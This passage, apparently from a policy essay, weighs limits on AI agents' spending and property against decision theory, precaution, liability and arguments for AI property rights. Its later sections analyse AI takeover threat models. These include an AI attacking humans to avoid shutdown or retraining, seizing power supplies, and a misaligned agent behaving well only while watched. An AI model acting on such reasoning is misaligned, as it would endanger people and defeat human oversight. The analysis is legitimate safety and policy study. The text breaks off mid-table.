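One repair, suggested in *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, is to group similar outcomes before applying the threshold, but the answer then depends on how they are grouped. Beckstead and Thomas formulate a better rule, which they call tail discounting. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end, up to a total probability equal to the threshold, except to break ties. Dividing a catastrophe into a thousand versions no longer affects whether it is ignored, because the versions all stay at the bad end and their probabilities add up.

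Tail discounting also has odd results, and Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse it. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a 1 in 101,000 chance of the worst catastrophe counts for nothing, but at 1 in 99,000 a bad enough catastrophe can again outweigh any certain loss. The rule also might not exclude AI catastrophes. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* points out that it probably wouldn't ignore even a tiny chance of human extinction, as long as even worse outcomes are likely enough to fill the ignored tail. Whether agents may have wallets would then depend partly on the chance of something worse than extinction. Kosonen also finds that discounting small probabilities can leave someone open to a series of trades that ends in a sure loss.

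The objection's force also depends on whether the probability threshold applies to each firm separately or to all firms together. A spending cap may lower the risk of a global catastrophe noticeably if every firm adopts it, but only negligibly if one firm does. Kosonen considers the view that people should look at what the group can achieve. In this spirit, *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, a digest of Kosonen's work, gives a deliberately cautious estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. If the group's effect is what counts, governments and industry bodies can't dismiss a risk merely because each firm's share of it is tiny.

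Tarsney (2023) adds that most real choices involve small differences in probability rather than small probabilities. A voter's candidate usually has a substantial chance of winning already, and one more vote raises it slightly. Similarly, a limit might lower the yearly risk of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9999999%. No outcome in these cases is improbable enough to ignore, but accepting an expensive limit for such a small reduction feels just as fanatical as acting on a tiny probability. Tarsney proves that anyone who consistently refuses all such trades must give up one of three plausible principles: preferences don't run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. He concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should treat these trades as optional rather than forbidden.

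### Stochastic dominance

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, had already offered a rule with this result. One option stochastically dominates another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a better chance for at least one level. Rejecting dominated options is among the least controversial principles in decision theory, but the rule alone rarely settles a choice. A firm without a cap has a better chance of a very good year but also a greater chance of a terrible one, so neither option dominates.

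Tarsney's addition is background uncertainty. People who care about how well the world goes overall don't know how well it will go for reasons unrelated to their choice. Let C be the cost of a limit that removes the whole risk of a catastrophe, p the probability of that catastrophe without the limit, and L the loss. Let s be the average amount by which everything else in the world turns out better or worse than expected. If those deviations follow a two-sided exponential distribution, the limit dominates when

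p(e^(−C/s) − e^(−L/s)) ≥ (1 − p)(1 − e^(−C/s)).

This means that, for any level of total value, the catastrophe is at least as likely as the cost of the limit to keep the total below that level. As L grows, e^(−L/s) approaches zero, so p must be at least 1 − e^(−C/s), or roughly C/s. The table uses invented figures of $1 billion for C and $10 trillion for s.

| Loss in the catastrophe | Expected loss favours the limit above | Dominance requires the limit above |
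|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 950 |
| $10 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 6,300 |
| $1 quadrillion | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 10,000 |
| $10^24 | 1 in 10^15 | About 1 in 10,000 |

For moderate losses, dominance gives nearly the same answer as expected loss. For enormous losses, its answer no longer depends on the size of the loss, so a Pascal's mugger gains nothing by claiming a larger one. At probabilities below 1 in 10,000, dominance neither requires nor rules out the limit, and a society may adopt it or not.

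The protection depends on s. If the background deviation were $10 quadrillion, the limit would become compulsory at about 1 in 10 million, so people who are more uncertain about the rest of the world come closer to fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas object to timid theories because they depend on distant facts in this way. Kosonen, following work by Jeffrey Sanford Russell, shows that this dependence is hard to avoid. If distant events that are the same under both options could never affect which one is better, stochastic dominance would imply fanaticism, and for gambles like the St Petersburg game the two principles contradict each other. Dominance is the more compelling principle, so some dependence on distant facts seems tolerable.

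### Tiny chances on both sides

Anyone who does let tiny probabilities decide has to count them on both sides. A cap might stop an agent from buying supplies that would have contained a pandemic. A ban on ownership might drive developers to a country where nobody monitors their agents, and one of those agents might cause the very disaster that the ban was meant to prevent. These stories are far-fetched, but so is a one in a quadrillion catastrophe. If r is the probability that a limit causes a loss of G, either by forfeiting a benefit or by provoking a disaster, the break-even condition becomes

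(p − q)L − rG > C.

Suppose L and G are both $10^24. If the limit prevents a catastrophe with a probability of 3 in 10^15 and causes one with a probability of 1 in 10^15, its expected benefit is $2 billion. If the probabilities are reversed, it does $2 billion of expected harm. No one could determine from evidence which is right. Yudkowsky also saw that unless the tiny probabilities cancel exactly, the smallest difference between them determines the choice.

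The fact that an action could either prevent or cause a disaster doesn't make the two outcomes equally likely. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, one reader objected that paying the mugger might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. For ordinary risks, evidence often shows which outcome is more likely. If there is good reason to think that a cap has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster and a 1 in a million chance of causing one, the second possibility hardly affects the decision.

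### Doing without tiny probabilities

Defenders of limits can answer that the probability isn't tiny. Pascal's mugging requires both enormous stakes and a minuscule probability, and *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on an online forum, criticizes people for applying the label to any case with high stakes. The economic models of AI risk use figures around 1%, which is a hundred trillion times Pascal's estimate of the probability that the mugger is honest. Whether such figures deserve trust is a separate question, but someone who accepts them can support a limit that removes a reasonable share of the risk without fanaticism.

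The answer is weaker for particular limits. Even if the yearly probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, a limit that would prevent only one catastrophe in a million lowers that probability by just one in a billion. If the limit cost $1 billion, it would be worth adopting only if the catastrophe would cost more than $10^18, several thousand times the yearly output of the world economy. Its supporters would again have to rely on an enormous loss to justify it.

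They can also make their case without extreme losses. The firm's cap reduces the damage from an emptied account by $4.95 million and costs $10,000 a year in missed bargains, so it pays for itself if the account has more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being emptied each year. Theft, fraud or a faulty update could empty it without any misaligned AI, and no sensible probability threshold would exclude such a risk. This argument is a safer basis for caps and approval steps, but it gives much less support to a general ban on ownership or to non-deployment, whose supporters usually appeal to catastrophes that no cap could contain.

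## The objection that precaution has its own costs

Someone who takes the danger seriously can still object that a limit does more harm than it prevents. Suppose a person has to approve each of the 1,000 payments the firm's agent makes a day. At two minutes per payment, approval takes about 33 hours of staff time a day. The delay can also create a danger. If one of the payments is for an urgent security update, the firm's servers stay open to attack until someone approves it.

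When a capped agent misses a bargain, the seller loses a sale too, so society loses more than the firm's $10,000 a year in the earlier example. Limits also favour operators who ignore them, and those may be the least careful. Suppose a cap halves each capped agent's risk, but some business moves to operators without caps, whose agents are five times as dangerous as the average agent was before the cap. The total risk then rises if more than a ninth of the business moves.

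### The charge of self-contradiction

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) takes the strong form of the precautionary principle to require regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that the side effects of regulation are risks too, so the principle forbids both regulating and doing nothing. *Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2005) makes the same case at book length, with examples such as DDT and genetic engineering.

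The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, had side effects of this kind. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) notes that some substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals, and that substitutes can cost many times more than CFCs, which slows the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. A regulator who followed the strong principle could neither have kept CFCs nor replaced them. Similarly, a rule that denies the firm's agent a wallet until somebody proves it safe would also forbid withholding the wallet until somebody proves that no late payment will cause serious harm.

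Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An emptied account would make the news, but a cheaper supplier that an agent never found would go unnoticed. Governments are also selective. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

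The objection doesn't apply to the weak form, which Sunstein calls sensible and which is all the four-premise argument requires. For the weak form, he suggests matching the response to the evidence, with research if it is weak, disclosure if it is stronger and controls if it is stronger still. For agents, that could mean logging payments first, publishing incidents next and imposing caps last. Sunstein also cites intermediate versions that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. One keeps an activity some margin below the level at which harm has appeared. Another requires the best available safeguards unless the operator can show no appreciable risk. The objection is weaker against these versions than against a ban, because they usually cause less harm of their own.

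*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), an essay for the Institute for Law and AI, concludes that American agencies should use cost-benefit analysis even for catastrophes. One of its examples is a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Strict precaution would keep the drug off the market. A regulator could ignore risks below some threshold, but the right threshold varies by risk, and setting it requires probabilities that the regulator could use directly in a cost-benefit analysis. Precaution also gives a government a reason to act on dangerous agents, but little help in choosing whether to cap their spending or ban them from owning property.

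Phillips-Robins asks agencies for a plausible explanation in words as well as numbers, because fat tails and tiny probabilities can produce absurd results. A regulator who proposed a wallet cap would have to estimate how much it lowers the risk and explain why a capped agent could do less damage. This requirement is reasonable for a ban that rests on a far-fetched disaster, but it is harder to meet for limits meant to guard against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

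### Alternatives to restriction

*The Proactionary Principle* (2005), by the futurist Max More, grew out of a 2004 summit held by the Extropy Institute, a group that promoted technological progress. It shifts the burden of proof to people who want to restrict a technology, and requires them to count lost opportunities as fully as direct harms. Under the principle, restrictions are acceptable only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable. Known threats take precedence over hypothetical ones, and decision makers must revisit each restriction later.

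The last requirement suits spending caps well, since a firm or regulator can give a cap an expiry date. But the probability requirement assumes what is in dispute, because it rules out any limit meant to prevent an improbable catastrophe. The principle also requires natural and technological risks to be treated equally, yet it places the whole burden of proof on one side. When there is little evidence either way, whoever bears that burden loses. More criticizes strong precaution for the same defect.

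In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Howell (2024) objects to general rules because risk management assumes that people know the possible outcomes. With generative AI they don't, so some harm is inevitable while society learns. Howell recommends rules specific to each use and arrangements for redress when harm occurs. An agent that books travel would then face different limits from one that trades electricity. This would avoid imposing the strictest limit on everyone, but an agent with a general-purpose wallet can move between uses, and a rule for travel bookings would not stop it from spending the travel budget on computing power.

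The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer resilience to restriction in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Resilience is society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. In practice, it might mean transfers that banks can reverse, or backup suppliers for firms that depend on agents. Such measures have an advantage over limits on AI, since a reversible payment helps whether an agent, a thief or an employee caused the problem. They offer much less protection against ruin. The two approaches also overlap, because limiting a firm's agent lets the firm survive a failure without having predicted its cause.

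### Steel's reply

Steel defends the precautionary principle against the charge that it contradicts itself, but rejects two of the usual defences. The first applies the principle only to harms supported by a minimum level of evidence. This fails because the evidence for a precaution's side effects may also reach that level, and the principle then recommends both for and against the precaution. The second considers only the danger that prompted the decision, as when doctors give surgical patients antibiotics against infection and disregard the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible and serious harm.

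Steel answers that precaution must be proportionate, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Each rule combines a type of harm, a level of evidence and a response, all of which can be adjusted to the case. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, quotes a version that Steel favours, under which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to a catastrophe. Steel thinks this rule supports a carbon tax without also recommending against it. Climate change could be catastrophic, whereas the tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world GDP by 2050, which is expensive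 but not catastrophic.

If there is a plausible mechanism by which agents with unlimited wallets could cause a market collapse, Steel's rule supports a cap. Agents would miss some bargains under the cap, but there is no plausible route from missed bargains to catastrophe, so the cap passes the consistency test. An overnight ban on all autonomous economic systems might fail that test. If markets depend on trading algorithms, withdrawing them all at once could cause the collapse that the ban was meant to prevent. A gradual ban might pass.

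The reply therefore rebuts the charge of self-contradiction, at least for mild limits, but it doesn't show that a limit is worth its cost. Only catastrophic costs matter to the consistency test. The efficiency requirement covers smaller costs too, but only for comparing one precaution with another, not with doing nothing. As Steel defines the two requirements, a limit that cost 3% of GDP and prevented very little could satisfy both if the alternatives cost even more.

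The philosopher Neil Manson, reviewing Steel, objects that the book never defines "catastrophe" or explains how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one. A ban on agents could pass or fail depending on the definition. Manson also suspects double counting, because Steel would have scientists use precautionary standards of evidence and regulators then apply a precautionary rule to the scientists' conclusions. Holm (2019), in *Deciding in the Dark*, considers Steel's scheme a strong response to the incoherence problem but worries that incoherence may still arise within it. (The philosopher Martin Peterson has a separate, formal argument that precaution conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, disputes three of its premises.)

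Steel also argues from history that governments have often done great harm by delaying action on environmental problems, while seriously harmful overregulation has been rare. If that pattern holds for agents, critics worry too much about the drawbacks of precaution. As Boyer points out, however, the record covers health and the environment, so applying it to limits on agents' money would require separate evidence.

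### False alarms and misses

Sunstein's objection and Steel's reply leave open how much evidence should be enough to impose a limit. Kaivanto treats this as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how to act on unreliable readings. Suppose the firm tests each agent and gives it a score. Dangerous agents tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so any cut-off will restrict some harmless agents (false alarms) and leave some dangerous ones unrestricted (misses). Lowering the cut-off reduces misses but adds false alarms.

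If the scores of harmless agents follow a bell curve around 0, those of dangerous agents follow one around d, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

x* = d/2 + (1/d) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)].

Here p is the probability that an agent is dangerous, F is the extra cost of a false alarm, M is the extra cost of a miss, and d measures how well the test separates dangerous agents from safe ones. For the firm, a false alarm costs $10,000 in lost bargains, and a miss costs the $4.95 million that the cap would have saved. The table is for a weak test, with d = 1, and an agent counts as dangerous if it would empty the account this year.

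| Probability that the agent is dangerous | Cut-off score | Harmless agents capped | Dangerous agents capped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.81 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.20 | 11% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | −1.11 | 87% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | −3.51 | Almost all | Almost all |

At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected cost per agent is $4,950 a year if the firm never uses the cap, $9,990 if it always does, and about $4,020 if it follows the test. A better test, with d = 2, would lower the cost to about $2,160. At 1 in 10, the firm should cap its agents without waiting for better evidence, which Kaivanto calls a red light. At 1 in 100,000, a green light, it should leave them uncapped. In the amber range between the two, it is best to wait and monitor.

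This approach avoids the contradiction because it counts any harm that a limit causes. Kaivanto argues that weak precaution is therefore compatible with a weak "innovation principle", which requires regulators to count the losses from blocking a new technology. Strong precaution in effect treats a miss, where a dangerous agent goes unrestricted, as infinitely bad, so the cut-off drops until every agent is restricted. The most extreme defenders of innovation in effect treat a false alarm, where a safe agent is restricted, as infinitely bad.

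If a test is uninformative, the decision depends only on whether pM is greater than (1 − p)F, a version of the break-even condition. Kaivanto expects this to polarise a public that distrusts the science. People whose cost estimates differ only slightly can reach opposite decisions, with no test result that both would accept.

Supervised trials, which regulators call sandboxes, let a firm use a new product under observation for a limited time, usually about six months. Kaivanto cites a count of 142 active sandboxes worldwide in 2024. A trial makes misses cheaper and may also improve the test. Suppose one agent in ten is dangerous and the account holds only $100,000 during the trial. Leaving a dangerous agent uncapped then costs $50,000 more than applying the $50,000 cap, instead of $4.95 million more. If a false alarm still costs $10,000, the cut-off rises from −3.51 to 1.09, so the firm no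 longer has to cap nearly every agent and can learn from the results.

Kaivanto doubts that sandboxes can cover general-purpose AI models, because nobody could list all their uses and the consequences of error in each. A trial of one agent's wallet for one type of purchase is much more manageable. But a misaligned agent that behaves well under observation would defeat the trial, as it would a cap raised in steps, because d would be close to zero.

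### Liability after harm

Critics of advance limits often prefer liability, under which firms may give their agents whatever resources they like but must pay for any harm the agents cause. Max More, for example, favours compensation and remediation over prohibition. Liability has an advantage because a firm that expects to pay for the whole loss has a reason to weigh the risk itself, and the firm usually knows more about its agents than a regulator does.

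But someone must be able to pay for the damage. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) reports a law firm's analysis that an AI system cannot own property or bear liability under current US law, so courts have to hold a user, developer, platform operator or other legal party responsible. If that party has only $10,000, a $1 million judgment deters it no more than a $10,000 one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by the legal economist Steven Shavell.

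*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) applies the problem to AI and restates Shavell's model. An operator with assets y, who may cause a larger harm h, chooses the spending on care, c, that minimises

c + p(c)y,

where p(c) is the probability of harm. The best choice for society would minimise c + p(c)h. The operator is too careless because its own loss stops at y. In the table below, h is $1 million and p(c) is 2% × e^(−c/1,000), so every $1,000 spent on care cuts the remaining probability by 63%.

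| Operator's assets | Spending on care | Probability of the $1 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | About $3,000 | 0.1% |
| $200,000 | About $1,390 | 0.5% |
| $10,000 | $0 | 2% |

The first $1,000 of care would save the operator with $10,000 only $126 in expected damages, although it would save the victims more than $12,000. In this example, anyone with less than $50,000 spends nothing on care. A large company could create the same problem deliberately by running its agents through a subsidiary with few assets.

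One remedy is a bond, money that the operator deposits in advance and forfeits if its agent causes harm. Full deterrence would require the small operator to post $990,000. If borrowing that sum cost 5% a year after interest earned on the deposit, the bond would cost $49,500 a year, more than double the $20,000 expected loss, and would in effect ban small operators. A bond of $190,000 would cost $9,500 a year and give the operator the same incentive as an operator with $200,000. The expected loss would fall by $15,000, which is more than the combined cost of the bond and the extra care.

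Insurance needs less capital, because an insurer can cover many operators who are unlikely to fail together. If the insurer can check how careful the operator is and charges a premium equal to the expected loss, spending $3,000 on care cuts the premium from $20,000 to $1,000, which gives the operator a strong reason to be careful. But the small operator wouldn't buy this insurance voluntarily, since its own expected loss without insurance is only $200, so the law would have to make it compulsory. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* notes that insurance can also make operators less careful if the insurer can't monitor them.

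Howell considers insurance a more constructive approach to uncertain outcomes than risk management. It should work reasonably well for mistaken orders, which are common enough for insurers to price and small enough for them to cover. Catastrophes are harder to insure because insurers have no record from which to calculate a premium, and because copies of one model may all fail at once. An insurer with $1 billion in capital could pay only 2% of the $50 billion loss from a million capped agents failing together. Even a company worth $1 trillion could pay only a tenth of a $10 trillion loss, and no insurer or claimant would survive human extinction.

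The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that AI developers underinvest in safety partly because they are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause, and concludes that the case for regulation is strong. Limits on resources can also make liability more effective. If an agent can do harm only by spending money, and a cap keeps the possible loss below what its operator can pay, the threat of a lawsuit again gives the operator a reason to be careful. Neither the cap nor the threat of a lawsuit would be enough against an agent that could cause far greater harm without spending much.

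## The opposing view that owning property would make AI systems safer

The threat of a lawsuit deters only someone with assets to lose, so it can't deter an AI system that owns nothing. Some writers conclude that a ban on ownership would make a catastrophe more likely. They think AI systems with their own money and property would have a stake in the legal order, and so less reason to overthrow it. If they are right, property would lower the risk and a ban would raise it, so the second and third premises of the argument for limits are false for ownership.

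### A conflict that neither side wants

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives the most detailed version of this view. It concerns future AI systems that are at least partly misaligned, can plan strategically, and have some chance, but no certainty, of defeating humanity. Under present law, such a system would be the property of the company that made it. The company would want to shut it down or retrain it, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement with an 80% overlap. The system would want to prevent this, since it can't pursue its goals after a shutdown. Courts, police and perhaps soldiers would support the company, so the system would have a reason to disable people in general and not only its owner.

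Salib and Goldstein model relations between humans and an AI as a two-player game in which each can attack the other or leave it alone. Humans attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it, while the AI attacks by permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
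| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Attacking is better for each player whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other player holds back, and 1,000 rather than nothing if the other player also attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

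Only the order of the payoffs matters, but that order depends on assumptions, chiefly that a successful attacker gains more than it loses and that attacking is better than having to defend. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. If real AI systems had less to gain from attacking, there would be less danger for property rights to remove.

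### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

One remedy would be to protect AI systems from the worst treatment, for instance by forbidding companies to delete them. A company could still make its AI work full time on human goals. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a right raises an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the payoff to humans who exploit it from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would yield 1,000, and humans still do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone, which would yield 3,000. Oddly, this peace depends on humans exploiting the AI. If they left it alone, it could attack them and gain 5,000.

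It is also fragile. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the players are still in a prisoner's dilemma, but humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting and keep more than 3,000 for themselves, and there is only 3,999 to divide. Humans also lose whatever the AI gains from the right, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it once they were losing too much. Humans who expected the AI to grow stronger would have a reason to attack while they could still win.

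### From one conflict to many trades

Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. If neither side can enforce the deal, each does better by taking what the other delivers and giving nothing back, so every trade is a prisoner's dilemma. If a court can make the defaulter pay, both do better by keeping the bargain. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each then gains 3. The AI would need property rights too, since otherwise its owner could confiscate the computing time. It would also need the right to sue people who damage it, since otherwise they could get better terms by threatening to destroy it. Corporations already have all these rights.

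The two sides can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Small trades can keep the peace instead, because an attack would end all trade. Each side could seize 5,000 by attacking, or gain 3 from every trade. Over 1,667 trades, those gains total 5,001, which is more than an attack would yield.

This threshold is harder to meet than it looks. In the model, a player who attacks ends up with 5,000 however long it has been trading, as if it lost all its earlier earnings. A real attacker would probably keep them, so only future trades would deter it. Salib and Goldstein also leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3/d, which exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%.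 With one trade a week, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 3% a year would do better to attack. With one trade a day, the limit is about 20% a year. Any chance that humans will revoke the AI's rights adds to its discount rate. Trade therefore deters an attack only if it is frequent and the AI expects its rights to last.

Even with trade, both sides may attack, because an AI that expects humans to attack does better by attacking too. Each side's restraint therefore depends on trusting the other. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, as a sign of good faith made credible by the sacrifice it requires. Their proposal conflicts with the option-value argument for banning ownership now and deciding again later, because ownership may be hard to reverse. They answer that people would readily override the rights if AI systems tried to take over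 and failed. But the more easily people can override the rights, the less reason an AI has to rely on them.

There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies involved groups of people with similar abilities, and neither group could replace the other's workers with copies of itself.

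### Whether AI systems would still want to trade

The argument assumes that AI systems will want something humans can supply. This condition is easy to meet at first, because humans own the computers. But once AI systems had bought the resources they valued most, humans would have little left to trade but their labour, and AI systems may eventually do every job better than people.

Salib and Goldstein reply that trade depends on comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she does better to pay an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers if doing the work itself would take computing power away from finding primes.

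An AI can copy itself, so its scarce resource would probably be chips or energy rather than time, and the conclusion depends on which. An AI short of chips gains by hiring people, because they don't need AI chips to live. But people do need energy, so an AI short of energy would use less of it by doing the work itself, and its incentive would be to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark." Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in that case. This is a serious gap, because everyone's safety would then depend on which input happened to be scarce.

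They also examine whether property could make AI systems more dangerous. They think it makes little difference for an AI that humans can reliably control, or for one that could defeat humanity with almost no losses, but that it matters for systems in between. In their model, these systems almost certainly attack if they have no rights, so granting rights can't make a conflict more likely. But rights could make the conflict worse if an AI used its wealth to grow until it no longer needed humans or faced a threat from them, and then attacked.

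To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to ownership. An AI could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight or spend money on weapons or political influence, and it might have to report what it used its computing power for. They would also deny AI systems a right to reproduce. Most of these duties are precautionary limits on resources, so Salib and Goldstein agree with supporters of an ownership ban that what an AI may buy and control should be restricted. They disagree about whether it should own anything at all.

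### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi defends AI ownership of property without assuming that AI systems will need human labour. People could live off their land and shares without working. Assadi argues that AI systems would leave this property alone because seizing it would make their own property less secure.

The blog post compares humans to Alaskans. Alaska's wealth, apart from federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who fear confiscation stop working and investing. The main historical example is the Bolsheviks' seizure of land and factories after 1917. Assadi says in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview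 from February 2026, that industrial output then fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so expropriation explains only part of the collapse.

This reasoning applies only to an AI that cares about what it will own later. Assadi told AXRP that it made no sense to give property rights to models such as Claude 4.5 Opus, and that only systems with consistent goals across many contexts should have them. The argument therefore gives the firm no reason to let its agent own a wallet unless the agent has lasting goals that the money would serve. It also doesn't address mistaken orders or theft.

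Second, if an AI could demand wages and keep them, a company that builds AI systems would recover its costs only by training an AI that chose to hand the money over. Assadi infers that wages would give companies a stronger commercial reason to solve alignment. They already have some reason to prevent a revolt, but most of the harm from one would fall on other people, whereas the company itself would lose any wages the AI kept.

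Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised two difficulties with this. Companies might stop building expensive systems that could keep their earnings, which would make the proposal in effect a pause on AI development. Assadi accepted that it might work as a pause, but only if alignment proved hard, and suggested that companies could keep a share of the wages. Filan also pointed out that a company able to train an AI to give up its wages could presumably train it not to rebel, so property rights would add little. Assadi replied that the values of later generations of AI systems may drift, and that property rights would protect people when alignment no longer did. But a misaligned AI might also hand over its wages, just as it might behave well in a supervised trial.

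### Filan's objections

If humans produce nothing, taking their property does not reduce economic output. Filan suggested on the AXRP podcast that AI systems could take property only from those who don't do useful work. Assadi answered that AI systems become obsolete too. A rule that the unproductive lose their property would threaten every system that expected a better model to replace it.

Filan then imagined a group of AI systems that do 60% of all work and have no such fear, because no later model can surpass them. Assadi thought the systems doing the other 40% might still feel threatened and refuse to work for the same pay. When Filan suggested that the dominant group could kill them and run copies of itself on their computers, Assadi replied that the weaker systems might destroy the computers first. The dominant group might also need small, cheap models for repetitive work, and would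 have to rebuild the ones it had destroyed. Each reply is plausible, but together they show that the argument works only if there are many kinds of AI system, the strong ones depend on the weak ones, and all of them look far ahead.

Another objection is that AI systems may coordinate much better than humans can. People take land from animals and eat pigs without worrying about the precedent. According to Assadi, people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer, whereas humans can. Amazon has far more advanced legal and software systems than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't seize his stock. AI systems might also find it hard to trust one another completely, because a neural network is difficult to inspect even for its owner. But the ice cream seller is protected by courts and police that Amazon doesn't control, whereas Assadi expects AI systems to own most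 of the world's property eventually, and they might then control the courts as well.

Filan also worried that respect for property might not recover once somebody had violated it. If each of 100 independent AI systems had a 0.5% chance of starting to expropriate humans, there would be a 39% chance that at least one did. Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AI systems might police one another to protect the system they all relied on.

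Even under a successful property system, humans might survive but lose much of what they own. Assadi thinks total expropriation has seldom been rational, but accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property sometimes has been. One example is Thomas Jefferson's policy of pressing Native Americans to adopt modern farming and give up most of their land, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just.

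Assadi told AXRP that the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or enslavement would be about 5% to 10% with AI property rights, and perhaps twice as high without them. Much of the remaining risk comes from a single AI that rapidly outgrows all others, since it would need nobody's cooperation. If these guesses were right, an ownership ban would add 5 to 10 percentage points of risk, which is more than most limits could remove.

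### Ownership by well-meaning systems

Ownership could cause problems even if AI systems were well aligned. Suppose the firm's agent wanted only to do good for humanity and could keep what it earned. It might decide it could do more good elsewhere than by booking travel, and the firm would then have to pay it enough to stay. Knowing that it understood human values imperfectly, it would probably give its money to the AI systems that understood them best, to spend on everyone's behalf. If millions of agents did the same, the recipients would in effect run an unelected world government funded by what people paid to AI systems.

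Such a government might do better than existing ones, but people would need to be very sure of its alignment and judgement before they let it develop. Until then, it seems safer for AI systems to manage money only as fiduciaries, who must act in the interest of a human owner. Any state law that denies AI systems ownership has to deal with an obvious loophole, which is that an AI could run a company that held property for it. The law could require human officers and human owners, but the founders of a charity could still tell its AI staff to choose which good causes to spend the money on.

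Salib and Goldstein's case for ownership applies to misaligned AI systems, because property may give them a reason to keep the peace. A well-meaning AI doesn't need that reason, and this case against ownership applies to it because owning property could still give it more power than people intended. A legislature that couldn't tell the two kinds of system apart would have to choose one rule for both.

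### Attempts and successes

Most of the disagreement about takeover fits into one expression. Let a be the probability that an AI attempts a takeover, and s the probability that an attempt succeeds. The probability of a takeover is then

P = a × s.

Owning property may make an AI system less likely to attack people, because it has something to lose, but it may also make an attack more likely to succeed, because the system has more resources to use. Property makes people safer only if it reduces the probability of an attack by a larger factor than it increases the probability that an attack succeeds.

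An example from Salib and Goldstein shows why property's effect on an AI's incentives is hard to separate from its effect on the AI's power. Suppose a war would destroy a fifth of all resources and leave the rest to the winner. An AI with an even chance of winning can expect to end up with 40% of the original resources, so it should prefer peace if it already has more than that. It would need more than 8% if its chance of winning were 10%, and more than 72% if its chance were 90%. An AI that owns nothing can expect to gain from war if it has any chance of winning. Property therefore gives an AI a reason for peace, but if the property also makes it more likely to win, it needs a larger share to stay peaceful.

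The table gives two cases with invented figures. The first system is already capable, so property only doubles its chance of success. The second is weak without money, and property makes it ten times as likely to succeed.

| | Attempt (a) | Success (s) | Takeover (P) |
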